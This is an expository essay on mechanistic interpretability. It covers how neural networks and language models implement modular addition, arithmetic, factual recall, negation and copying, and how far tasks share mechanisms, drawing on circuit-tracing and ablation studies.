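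This network used a procedure that Zhong and colleagues call the Pizza. It takes the midpoint between the two numbers instead of adding their angles. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and the midpoint between 7 and 9 lies in the opposite direction, toward 8. Both pairs add up to 4 on a clock, and every other pair that adds up to 4 also has its midpoint on the line through 2 and 8. Each answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer from the line nearest the midpoint. The areas around the lines look like slices of a pizza.

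The weakness of this method is that numbers on opposite sides of the circle have their midpoint at the center. On a clock, this happens with 1 and 7, which add up to 8, and also with 2 and 8, which add up to 10. All the lines go through the center, so the midpoint gives no information about the answer. The formula for the Pizza's scores shows the same problem:

$$\text{score}(c) = \left|\cos\left(\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{59}\right)\right| \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{59}\right)$$

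The right-hand factor is the Clock's score. The left-hand factor is 1 if the two numbers are the same and close to 0 if they are nearly opposite. When k = 1 and the numbers are 29 apart, the left-hand factor is only 0.03, so right and wrong answers get nearly the same score.

Again, the network compensates by using several frequencies, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't on another. The Pizza network got 32.8% of the answers right with only one of its circles, 91.4% with three, and 100% with six. The Clock network needed only three for a perfect score.

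Zhong and colleagues also varied the strength of attention between these two extremes. As they increased it, networks changed quite abruptly from Pizza to Clock, though some seemed to be hybrids. Many networks fit neither description. Only about 34% of the one-layer networks and 6–12% of those with two to four layers arranged the numbers in clean circles, so the best-understood circuits may not be the most common.

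### One algorithm or several

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of a single algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which can be used to find a number from its remainders. For example, if the answer to a problem modulo 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, it must be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, 23, 36 and so on. The only number from 0 to 90 in both sequences is 10. The two remainders are enough to identify the answer because 91 is 7 × 13.

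Since 113 is prime, it can't be split up this way. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use approximate groups instead. A neuron responds to numbers that are close together on the circle for its frequency. At frequency k = 1, the numbers closest to 13 are 12 and 14, while at k = 2 they are 69 and 70. No wrong answer stays close to 13 at every frequency the network uses, so combining the groups identifies 13.

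This description makes predictions that could have been false, so it would not fit just any network that gets the right answers. The number of frequencies should grow with the logarithm of the modulus, so squaring the modulus should only about double the number of frequencies. McCracken and colleagues found logarithmic growth in every type of network they compared. They also trained networks to add modulo 66, which is not prime, and found that these networks favored frequencies that divide the numbers into exact groups. They could replace first-layer neurons with simple waves without reducing accuracy.

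In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute whether real networks ever use the Clock. They examined two trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one of each type. If a network had already added the angles, the inputs to its first layer of neurons should form a circle. In both networks they formed a filled disc, as expected for the Pizza.

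This casts doubt on the multiplication step in the example of 55 + 71, but much less on the final scores. Nanda and colleagues found that a weighted sum of the cosine scores explained 95% of the variation in their network's output. The dispute is about how a network gets from two separate numbers to the angle of their sum.

The more abstract description is the relevant one for Beckmann and Queloz's tiers, because two networks can have the same general procedure even if their weights carry it out differently. The Pizza algorithm is a harder case because a single one of its circles fails on whole classes of inputs, so only the combination of circles is general enough to count as such a procedure.

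All of these networks learned just one task. Beckmann and Queloz also cite circuits in large models, including one in Claude 3.5 Haiku that detects when a line of text is about to reach its maximum length, partly by rotating its representation of the number of characters so far. Large models also use several frequencies for ordinary addition, alongside cruder methods.

### Crystallized and fluid understanding

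Training creates these circuits, and they don't change during use. Beckmann and Queloz call this crystallized understanding, after the psychological term for knowledge and skills a person has already learned. A model with fluid understanding could discover a new principle while working on an unfamiliar problem.

Beckmann and Queloz thought models were much weaker in this respect. Their main evidence was François Chollet's series of tests, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC-AGI). Each puzzle in the early versions shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In one example, blue pixels fall until they hit a red one. People usually found these puzzles intuitive, while language models struggled. Critics concluded that the models only combine heuristics or stored program templates. Beckmann and Queloz reply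 that a stored template can still embody a grasp of structure, as it does in modular addition.

The claim that models do badly on these tests is now out of date. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the annual competition on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses interactive games in which the player isn't told the rules or the goal. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the standard setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and 99.9% with a different setup, according to the news site EconoTimes (October 2026).

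The setup can make such a large difference because these games require a player to remember what it has learned. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes letting an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, keep its reasoning from one step to the next and compress it when it became too long. With these settings, the model solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had solved any level after the first.

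The settings didn't change the model's weights, so they can't have given it new circuits. Evidently the model could already work out the rules of the game, but it lost much of that work between steps. Suppose it discovers that touching a red tile opens a door. If it keeps a record, its existing circuits can apply the rule on the next move. Otherwise it has to discover the rule again.

A model with fixed weights can still have fluid understanding. The induction head is a very simple example. Training fixes the circuit, but the connection between "Michael" and "Jordan" comes from the input text. More complex circuits might apply a newly discovered rule in a similar way. On this view, crystallized and fluid understanding differ mostly in where the principle is stored. The rule for modular addition is in the weights, while the rule about the red tile is in the model's notes and temporary activations.

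This also affects which system should be credited with understanding. The model with its notes may understand the game, even if the model alone would not. Some systems make the distinction even less clear by adapting to each new puzzle, which can include changing their weights during the test.

### What new discoveries show about mechanism

ARC-AGI puzzles follow rules that their designers already know, whereas a model that solves an open research problem has to find a principle that nobody has given it.

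One such problem was the cycle double cover conjecture, which OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol has solved. A graph is a set of points joined by lines. The conjecture says that if removing any single line from a graph leaves all the points connected, one can choose a set of loops that together pass along every line exactly twice. The outlines of a cube's six faces do this, for example, because each edge belongs to two faces.

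The model can't have retrieved a complete proof from memory, because nobody had found one before. The result also looks like fluid understanding, since a single proof covers infinitely many graphs. But a written proof doesn't show what kind of mechanism inside the model produced it.

A long search is one possibility. Anthropic has described how an unreleased version of Claude found a new lower bound while working on the Riemann hypothesis. It first tried 650 ideas, and none worked. After a staff member told it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. They ran 2,400 commands, wrote hundreds of short programs and made thousands of numerical checks.

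With good enough checks, a search like this can succeed even if most of the ideas are bad. If one idea in a thousand is right and the model can recognize it, the model will need a thousand attempts on average. It could get its ideas from many partial heuristics, without a unified grasp of the subject, and use the checks to eliminate the failures.

But there are so many possible proofs and programs that random guessing would almost never produce a useful one, so the model's suggestions must reflect a good deal of mathematical structure. That counts strongly against the deflationary view, but the model could be using either a few general principles or a large collection of narrower techniques.

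Interventions could help distinguish these possibilities. If a model grasped the principle behind its proof, many of the same components should matter when it explains the proof, adapts it to a related problem and finds the mistake in a faulty version. If it relied on separate techniques, removing some components might destroy one of these abilities and leave the others intact. This would be a very large project, because even the tiny network that adds modulo 113 took Nanda and colleagues a lot of manual work to analyze.

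## Several mechanisms working on one problem

Large language models are much harder to analyze than a network that only adds modulo 113, but researchers have examined how these models handle short problems such as 36 + 59. The researchers often find several mechanisms working on the same problem, which Beckmann and Queloz think is typical of language models. On their view, the mechanisms differ greatly in quality but work in the same pass, where they may support the same answer, support rival answers or suppress each other.

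Mechanisms can also run in parallel without differing in quality. The network that adds modulo 113 uses five frequencies, but it does the same calculation for each one on a different circle, so they are hardly a mixture. Evidence that a model mixes better and worse mechanisms has to show both that the mechanisms are separate and that some are better than others.

### Tracing routes with attribution graphs

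An attribution graph is a diagram of the features that contributed to a particular output and of how they affected one another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, make one as follows:

1. They train a substitute for the model's MLPs, which they call a cross-layer transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, it has a huge number of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones.
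2. They run the model on one prompt and record its attention patterns, which they then hold fixed. Wherever the substitute's output differs from the real MLP's, they add a correction.
3. They calculate how much each active feature adds to every later feature and to the logits.
4. They keep the strongest contributions and group similar features by hand.
5. They change some of the features in the real model and check whether the effects match the graph.

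With the attention patterns fixed, the contribution of a feature s to a later feature t is a simple product:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of s and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection from s to t. The total input to t is the sum of these contributions. If a "Michael Jordan" feature has an activation of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a basketball feature, it contributes 2. If a "sport" feature contributes 1, the total is 3, and two-thirds of it comes from the "Michael Jordan" feature. A route is a chain of such contributions from the prompt to the output, and two routes are parallel if they go through different features.

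An attribution graph treats attention patterns as fixed, so it shows what information moved between tokens but not why. For example, if a text mentions Aunt Sally and a later sentence reaches the word "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph links the earlier "Sally" to the answer but omits the step that matches the second "Aunt" with the first, which is the interesting part of an induction head.

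The corrections are also unexplained, and they aren't small. Even with 30 million features, the largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an average error of 21.7%. The graph leaves out features that other features have suppressed, unless the researchers look for them. This is a serious drawback for studying competition between mechanisms, because the graph may not show the losing one.

The substitute could even reach the same outputs by different means. When Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the substitute and the real model in the same way, the effects were similar one layer later but differed more with each further layer. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which released the method for use on open models, accordingly says the graphs "(partially)" reveal a model's steps. Researchers from five organizations have replicated and extended the work, according to an overview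 by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath. The graphs are a good source of hypotheses, but most of the evidence comes from the interventions on the real model.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=". One route in the graph starts with the rough size of the numbers and leads to a feature for sums near 92. Another starts with the final digits. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates features for sums that end in 5. A third route has intermediate precision. The routes come together in the last layers, where they activate a feature for sums that end in 95 and raise the logit of "95".

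Invented scores show how this can work:

| Possible answer | Points for being near 92 | Points for ending in 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 92 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 95 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 105 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The rough estimate alone would favor 92, and the last digit alone couldn't decide between 85, 95 and 105. Only the total favors 95.

The model needs features for particular pairs of digits, such as 6 and 9, for a mathematical reason. A feature's input is the sum of a contribution from the first number, g(a), and one from the second, h(b), and the feature is active if this sum is above zero. Suppose a single feature had to detect all pairs of digits that add up to 5, including 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But

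$$[g(1)+h(4)] + [g(2)+h(3)] = [g(1)+h(3)] + [g(2)+h(4)]$$

If both brackets on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be positive too. The feature would therefore also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which add up to 4 and 6. The model avoids this by using some features to detect particular pairs and later features to collect all the pairs that give the same last digit. So this route relies on a memorized table, much like the one children learn. The table covers only pairs of digits but works for much larger numbers.

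To test whether the routes are separate, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of selected features. Reversing the feature for a final 6 weakened the whole last-digit route but left the estimate of the sum's size mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98. It may have kept the 9 in the tens place and added the final 9 to itself to get the last digit, but this doesn't explain why reversing the feature for the final 9 produced 91 instead of 92. When the researchers reversed the features for rough size instead, the last-digit route was unaffected.

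That is strong evidence for separate routes in this prompt. The connections between features have a similar structure across all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, so 36 + 59 is probably not a special case. The evidence that the routes differ in quality is weaker, because the exact route is no better than the approximate one at finding the answer by itself.

### Heuristics and helices

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied arithmetic in individual neurons. They tested four open models (two sizes of Llama 3, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J) on short problems in the four basic operations, such as 226 − 68. Using a method called activation patching, they replaced one component's activations with those from a different problem, such as 21 + 17, and measured how much the probabilities of the two answers changed.

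In the smaller Llama 3 model, a few attention heads carry the numbers and the operator to the last token, and the MLPs in the second half of the model produce the answer there. This circuit kept 96% of the model's performance when the researchers replaced everything else with average values. They could also keep only about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of those MLP layers without losing much performance.

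Many of these neurons follow a recognizable rule. One is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even. For 226 − 68, many neurons each raise the logit of 158 a little, and no single neuron gives the answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and they matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one type of rule.

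The researchers then removed all the neurons of one type. Accuracy on problems that fit that type's rule, which had averaged 95%, fell by an average of 29%, while accuracy on other problems fell less. So each rule helps with the problems it fits, but the model rarely depends on just one rule.

Nikankin and colleagues also looked at earlier stages of Pythia's training. Heuristics already accounted for most of its arithmetic performance at the first stage where that performance was good, 23,000 steps into 143,000. More of the heuristics found in the final model appeared gradually after that. Unlike the small network that learned to add modulo 113, Pythia showed no sign of replacing one mechanism with a better one.

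Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe something much more like a single algorithm. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In their account, a model represents each number n by its position on a line and on four circles:

$$\text{helix}(n) = C \left[\, n,\ \cos\frac{2\pi n}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\, \right] \quad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

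Each T has one cosine and one sine, where T is how many numbers it takes to go once around the circle. C is a table of coefficients that the researchers fit to the model's activations. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, like the handrail of a spiral staircase.

The model can then add numbers by adding angles, as in the Clock algorithm for modular addition. On the circle for T = 10, 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. Their sum is 540 degrees, or 180 after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of numbers ending in 5. On the circle for T = 100, the angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, and their sum, 342, is the position of 95.

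Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by patching it into GPT-J in place of the model's real activations for the first number. At the best layer, the real activations raised the logit of the correct answer by 8.34 and the helix raised it by 7.21, about 86% as much. A standard statistical summary with the same number of dimensions raised it by 6.13. They also found that attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, bring the two helices to the last token, MLPs in layers 14–18 build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer.

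With only the most important 1% of its neurons kept, GPT-J still solved 80% of the problems. Replacing the inputs to those neurons with combinations of waves preserved about three-quarters of the reduced model's performance. However, the experiments didn't identify the step in which the model combines the two angles.

The percentages from the two studies don't show which account is better. The 96% in Nikankin and colleagues' study applies to the whole circuit, regardless of what its neurons do. The three-quarters figure in Kantamneni and Tegmark's study comes from comparing their formula with a model that had most of its neurons already removed.

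The two descriptions are also largely compatible. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 has a pattern that repeats every ten numbers, so it could use the circle for T = 10. A neuron that responds to a range of results could use the line or the circle for T = 100. Ameisen and colleagues found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that resemble these neurons, but some other features, such as one for numbers that start with 95, don't fit the wave description.

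The disagreement is about whether the heuristics depend on a common representation of the sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark think GPT-J builds this representation first and that later neurons read the answer from it. In a true bag of heuristics, each rule would work without it. An experimenter could test this by damaging the helix for the sum while leaving the helices for the two numbers intact. If most of the rules about the result failed together, they would be parts of one algorithm. If many survived, the model would have several ways to add.

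Models may differ in how they add. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the helix for the sum had less effect in Llama 3.1 8B, which got 98% of the sums right, than in the two weaker models. They accept that the Clock could be one method among several. All the models in these two studies treat a short number as one token, and a model that splits numbers into digits would have to add differently.

### Facts from two directions

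*Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) found that the model Pythia-2.8b recalls facts by combining partial answers. In the prompt "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", the subject suggests Italy and Rome, and the relation ("is in the country of") suggests Italy, Spain and other countries, so Italy gets support from both.

An attention head's output is a weighted sum over the tokens it attends to, so Chughtai and colleagues could split its effect on the correct answer into a part from the subject and a part from the relation. They called it a subject head if the subject part was more than ten times the relation part, and a relation head if the reverse was true. Mixed heads draw substantially on both. MLPs also raise the scores of many answers that fit the relation.

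Each type of head is crude by itself. Relation heads raise the scores of much the same countries whatever the subject is. Subject heads can raise the scores of words that fit the subject but don't answer the question. When the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of", some of them still raise the score of "basketball".

Ameisen and colleagues found the same division in an 18-layer research model, which completed "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at 65% confidence. One route runs from "plays" and "sport" to sports in general. Another runs from Jordan's name to basketball and also lowers the score of "football". Suppressing the features at the start of either route strongly affected the answer but affected the other route much less.

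A model may also use more than one route to retrieve paired items from the prompt itself. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when World War II ended and offered 1776 as answer A, 1945 as B and 1865 as C. To answer "B", the model has to find the right year and then the letter paired with it. The graph contained one route through a feature for text that follows "(B)" and another directly from the letter. The first might depend on features that mark the correct option, which interventions showed to be important. The second might depend on a kind of tag that the model attaches to both the letter and the year. But attention carries out most of these steps, so the graph can't confirm either explanation.

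### When a worse mechanism wins

Negation can't work by adding up suggestions in the same way, because "not" suggests no answer of its own. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested six open models on 648 pairs of prompts, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and the same sentence without "not". The models preferred the right answer in 92–97% of the positive prompts but only 45–58% of the negative ones.

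Adding "not" shifted the models' scores in the right direction in at least 95% of the pairs. But a shift in the right direction can be too small to correct the answer. If "frog" leads "mammal" by 4 points without "not" and by only 1 point with it, the model has responded to the negation but still gives the wrong answer.

Zhou and colleagues traced the problem to attention in the later layers, which promotes words associated with "amphibian" whether or not the sentence negates it. From a chosen layer onward, they let the last token attend only to itself and the first token. Accuracy on the negative prompts rose in all six models, for example from 45% to 66% in Mistral 7B. The researchers picked the best layer for each model after seeing the results, so the gains are somewhat overstated, and about a third of the answers were still wrong. But removing part of a model can't give it a new ability,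 so the models must already have contained a better mechanism.

This is the clearest example here of what Beckmann and Queloz have in mind. One mechanism uses the sentence's structure and the other a shallow association, and they push toward different answers in the same pass.

In the better mechanism, attention in the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B promotes words that fit the negated phrase, such as "solid" for "not gas", and lowers the scores of words for the thing negated. Zhou and colleagues found the first effect in more than 80% of their examples and the second in more than 30%. The test was equally lenient for both effects, since one related word among the top ten in any of nine layers was enough.

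Syllogisms seem to produce a similar conflict. According to Beckmann and Queloz, work by Kim and colleagues and by Valentino and colleagues identified a circuit that correctly processes an argument's logical form, but mechanisms that respond to the argument's content can override it. A model is less likely to accept "All apples are vegetations. All vegetations are institutions. Some apples are institutions" than an argument that apples are fruits because they are edible fruits.

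These two arguments are an imperfect comparison because they differ in form as well as plausibility. The first has a conclusion about "some" apples, and the second has one about "all" apples. The first is also valid only if we assume that apples exist. A better test would keep the form the same and change only the nouns.

### When two routes are two mechanisms

A child who adds numbers in columns works out the ones and then the tens, but nobody would say that she has two mechanisms for addition. Finding two routes in a model therefore isn't enough to show that it has two mechanisms. Three tests can help:

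- **Separate removal:** if researchers disable one route, the other should keep working.
- **Different inputs:** each route should respond to some cases that the other doesn't.
- **Different errors:** when one route fails or dominates, the mistakes should be characteristic of it.

The cases above do unequally well on these tests:

| Routes | Separate removal | Different inputs | Different errors |
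|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and relation in factual recall | Largely yes | Yes | Yes |
| Negation and the amphibian–frog shortcut | Yes, for the shortcut | Yes | Yes |
| Rough size and last digit in 36 + 59 | Largely yes | Apparently not | Yes |
| Two frequencies in modular addition | Yes | No | Yes |
| Promoting and suppressing words in negation | Not shown | No | Unknown |

The first two cases are the best candidates for separate mechanisms. Promoting "solid" and suppressing "gas" may be two effects of one mechanism, because the same attention layers do both. The two frequencies pass two of the tests, but they do the same calculation, so it makes more sense to call them copies of one mechanism.

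The addition routes are a borderline case. Researchers can disrupt them separately, but both seem to work on every sum and neither can solve one alone. They are like the ones and tens columns in that respect, but they are different kinds of computation, since one looks up digits and the other estimates. Ameisen and colleagues suggest calling this a "Graph of Heuristics" because simple rules feed into more precise ones. That description seems better than treating the rules as either fully independent or a single neat algorithm.

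Counting features is a poor way to count mechanisms, because features become more specific as a transcoder or sparse autoencoder grows. When Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", no feature was active in all of them. The tests should therefore apply to groups of components that do the same job.

### Backup components

Removing components one at a time can give a misleading result if other components change what they do in response. A backup component contributes little in normal operation but takes over when another component fails. Wang and colleagues found backup attention heads in GPT-2 when the model had to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". When they removed the heads that normally copy "Mary", other heads began to copy it.

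Suppose one head adds 3 to the logit of "Mary" and a second adds nothing. If an experimenter removes the first, the second adds 2.5. The logit drops by only 0.5, so the first head looks unimportant even though it supplied the entire original increase of 3. The second head contributed nothing on the original input, though the experiment makes it look like a parallel mechanism.

To tell the difference, researchers can measure what the remaining components contribute before and after the removal. If their contributions stay the same, they were already working in parallel, but if the contributions rise, at least some of the components are backups. Removing both together will do much more damage than the two separate removals combined.

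Nikankin and colleagues give two reasons why removing one type of arithmetic heuristic doesn't destroy the model's performance. Some neurons don't respond to all the problems that fit their rule, and other types of heuristic continue to support the correct answer. The heuristics would then simply be working in parallel, but an accuracy score can't rule out that some neurons also increased their contribution after the removal. This protection is limited, since removing 25 of the relevant neurons from each layer of Pythia brought accuracy close to zero.

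## How far different tasks use different mechanisms

A model that uses several mechanisms to work out one sum might use much the same ones for everything else, or it might have largely separate ones for arithmetic, grammar and recalling facts. Beckmann and Queloz advise judging understanding task by task. The more mechanisms two tasks share, the more we can infer about a model's understanding of one from its understanding of the other.

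### Two ways of copying text

Even copying involves two mechanisms. Token heads, such as the induction head that completes "Michael" with "Jordan", copy one token at a time. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found other attention heads, called concept heads, that copy whole words. When a model is about to copy "windowpane", which it splits into "window", "p" and "ane", the token heads attend to "window", the next token, while the concept heads attend to "ane", because models usually gather a word's meaning at its last token.

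To find these heads, Feucht and colleagues took each head's output from a prompt where the model was about to copy a certain word, and inserted it into a prompt that gave the model no reason to produce that word. A concept head raised the probability of the word's second token, one step ahead of the token the model was about to write, which suggests that the head carried the whole word. When random tokens replaced the word, the largest effects were at most a third as large.

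The researchers then removed each type of head from Llama 2 7B and tested the model on lists of words:

| Task | Without the token heads | Without the concept heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense tokens | Fails | Unaffected |
| Translating words, giving synonyms or antonyms | Still works | Much worse |
| Copying English words | Still works | Still works |

With its 32 strongest token heads removed, the model paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to copy, changing "in many cases have caught myself" to "I have caught myself many times". A larger Llama model rewrote a short Python loop more compactly.

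The concept heads seem to carry meanings that don't belong to any one language. Feucht and colleagues recorded these heads' outputs while the model translated the Spanish word for "child" into Italian. When they inserted those outputs while the model was translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese, it wrote the Chinese word for "child".

This is good evidence for separate mechanisms, because each removal damages a task that the other does not. Token copying belongs below all of Beckmann and Queloz's tiers, while concept copying depends on representations like those of the conceptual tier. However, some heads do both kinds of copying, and the results were less clear for Pythia-6.9B, one of the four models. Token heads may also help with translation when every word is a single token.

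### Removing weights that few texts use

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for a similar division across a much wider range of tasks. Their method starts from the loss, a number that measures how badly a model predicts a text. Near the end of training, changing the weights by a small amount ε in some direction raises the loss by about

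$$\tfrac{1}{2} h \varepsilon^2$$

where h is the curvature in that direction. If h is large, even a small change does a lot of damage. If it is close to zero, the model hardly depends on that direction.

A memorized text typically has very high curvature in a few directions, because a small change to the weights can ruin the recitation. But the curvature in these directions is low when averaged over many texts. Suppose one direction serves only to recite a single text out of 1,000. Its curvature might be 100 for that text and 0 for the others, which averages to 0.1. Another direction might help a little with every text and have a curvature of 2 for each. Ranking directions by average curvature therefore puts the widely used one first.

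Calculating all the curvatures of a large model exactly is impractical, so Merullo and colleagues used an approximation. They split each table of weights into components, each of which reads from one input direction j and writes to one output direction i. The curvature of a component is roughly

$$\lambda_i \, \mu_j$$

where μⱼ is the average squared activation along the input direction and λᵢ measures how strongly the loss depends on the output direction. The product is small if few texts activate the input or if the output rarely matters.

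They estimated these numbers from about 20 million tokens and then removed the components with the lowest curvature from three late MLP layers of the model OLMo-2 7B. The method doesn't need a list of memorized texts, although the researchers used one to choose the layers. Before the edit, the model could recite almost all of their memorized training passages exactly. Afterward, it could recite only 3.4% of them. Other abilities suffered much less:

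| Kind of task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Answering questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

The edit lowered the model's score on trivia questions from 78.0% to 64.8% when the model had to answer from memory, but only from 76.0% to 72.0% when the prompt included the relevant Wikipedia page. The edit therefore mostly damaged the recall of facts and left the ability to find an answer in a text largely intact.

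The edit didn't damage all facts equally. Accuracy on the names of companies' chief executives fell by 78%, while accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, barely changed. A fact that appears in many texts might depend on weights the model uses for many texts, which the edit keeps. So even recalling facts may not be a single ability with a single mechanism.

The edit hurt arithmetic more than one might expect, given how well reasoning survived. The score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, fell from 67.5% to 44.7%. In one problem about the number of sheep in three cities, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original model and correctly found that the cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260.

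Low average curvature shows only that the model uses a component on few texts, not that it memorized its sums. A precise general method of addition, like the one Kantamneni and Tegmark describe, could also have low curvature if most texts contain no sums. Merullo and colleagues accept that the components they removed might include such structures. Curvature therefore can't show which tier a component belongs to.

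The percentages also make the result for reasoning look a little stronger than it is. The score on Boolean expressions rose from 76.4% to 81.2%, but in the researchers' own example of an improvement, the edited model wrongly evaluates "False or not True" as true before reaching the right answer. On a test of tracking seven shuffled objects, the score rose from 15.2% to 16.8%, but guessing would give about 14%. The model showed almost no ability on this test before the edit, so the test can't show whether the edit preserved that ability. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

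### Comparing circuits

Another way to compare tasks is to find the circuit for each one and measure how much the circuits overlap. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), also called Jaccard overlap, which divides the number of parts that two circuits share by the number of different parts in both together:

$$\text{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two circuits have 10 connections each and share 4, they have 16 different connections between them, so the IoU is 4/16, or 0.25. The IoU is also 0.25 (10/40) if a circuit of 10 connections lies entirely inside a circuit of 40. The same score can therefore mean that the two tasks share a minority of their connections or that one task uses every connection the other uses.

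Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, 2025) used IoU to test whether models handle the form of language separately from its other uses, as human brains seem to. Their formal tasks included choosing "are" after "The keys on the cabinet" and forming the plural of made-up words like "trult". Their functional tasks included naming capitals and keeping track of which object is in which box. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance, in five models with 2–8 billion parameters.

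The overlaps were low everywhere. The median IoU was 0.15 between two formal tasks, 0.11 between two functional tasks and 0.11 between a formal and a functional one. These scores are well above chance, since two random circuits that each contain 2% of a model's connections would have an IoU of about 0.01. But by this measure, the models have no single region for grammar, because the circuits for different grammatical tasks differ from one another almost as much as they differ from the circuit for naming capitals.

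Hanna and colleagues also tested whether one task's circuit could do another task's work. They kept the connections in the circuit as they were and replaced the activity in all the others with activity from a prompt that calls for a different answer, such as "The key on the cabinet". They scored the result as

$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\emptyset}{m - m_\emptyset}$$

Here m is the intact model's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one, $m_\emptyset$ is that difference when everything comes from the other prompt, and $m_C$ is that difference when only the circuit is intact. Suppose the right answer is "are", and the intact model scores it 4 points above "is", but 4 points below "is" when everything comes from the other prompt. If the model scores "are" 3 points below "is" with a borrowed circuit, F is (−3 + 4)/(4 + 4), or about 0.13.

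The median was 0.11 between two formal tasks and 0.14 between two functional ones. When the researchers used a circuit from the other group, the medians were 0.01 and 0.05. As the invented example shows, even 0.11 is far from enough to do the task. Still, the pattern was consistent enough that a clustering program separated all the formal tasks from the functional ones. The models may therefore share some machinery across grammatical tasks, but most of each circuit is specific to its task.

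### Larger models

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) found a much clearer division in six models with 24–123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they identified the 0.1% of MLP neurons with the largest estimated effect on the answer. These sets of neurons overlapped by an average of 12.9% between tasks in the same domain and 3.0% between tasks in different domains.

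They then disabled the neurons for one task and tested the model on another. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points if the second task was in the same domain and by 2.5 points if it wasn't:

| Domain of the disabled neurons | Drop on other tasks in the domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | Less than 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
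| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The models made grammatical mistakes but could mostly still reason after losing neurons used for language tasks. When they instead lost neurons used for physical reasoning, they wrote grammatical sentences with wrong conclusions.

This is stronger evidence than the overlap alone, because it shows what the neurons do. But even within a domain, the neurons were far from identical. For two sets of equal size, an IoU of 12.9% means they share about 23% of their members. The average for a domain also includes very similar tasks, such as arithmetic problems in different formats, which makes the domain look more unified.

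It is hard to tell why Han and colleagues found a language region when Hanna and colleagues didn't. Size is one possible reason. The studies also used different tasks and different units (neurons in one, mainly connections in the other). Han and colleagues compared sets of a fixed size, while Hanna and colleagues let the size vary.

Vocabulary might explain some of the separation, since arithmetic problems contain numbers and social ones mention people. Han and colleagues checked this with GPT-2, an older model that couldn't do their reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from everything else but didn't separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another, even though GPT-2 can represent the meanings of the words involved.

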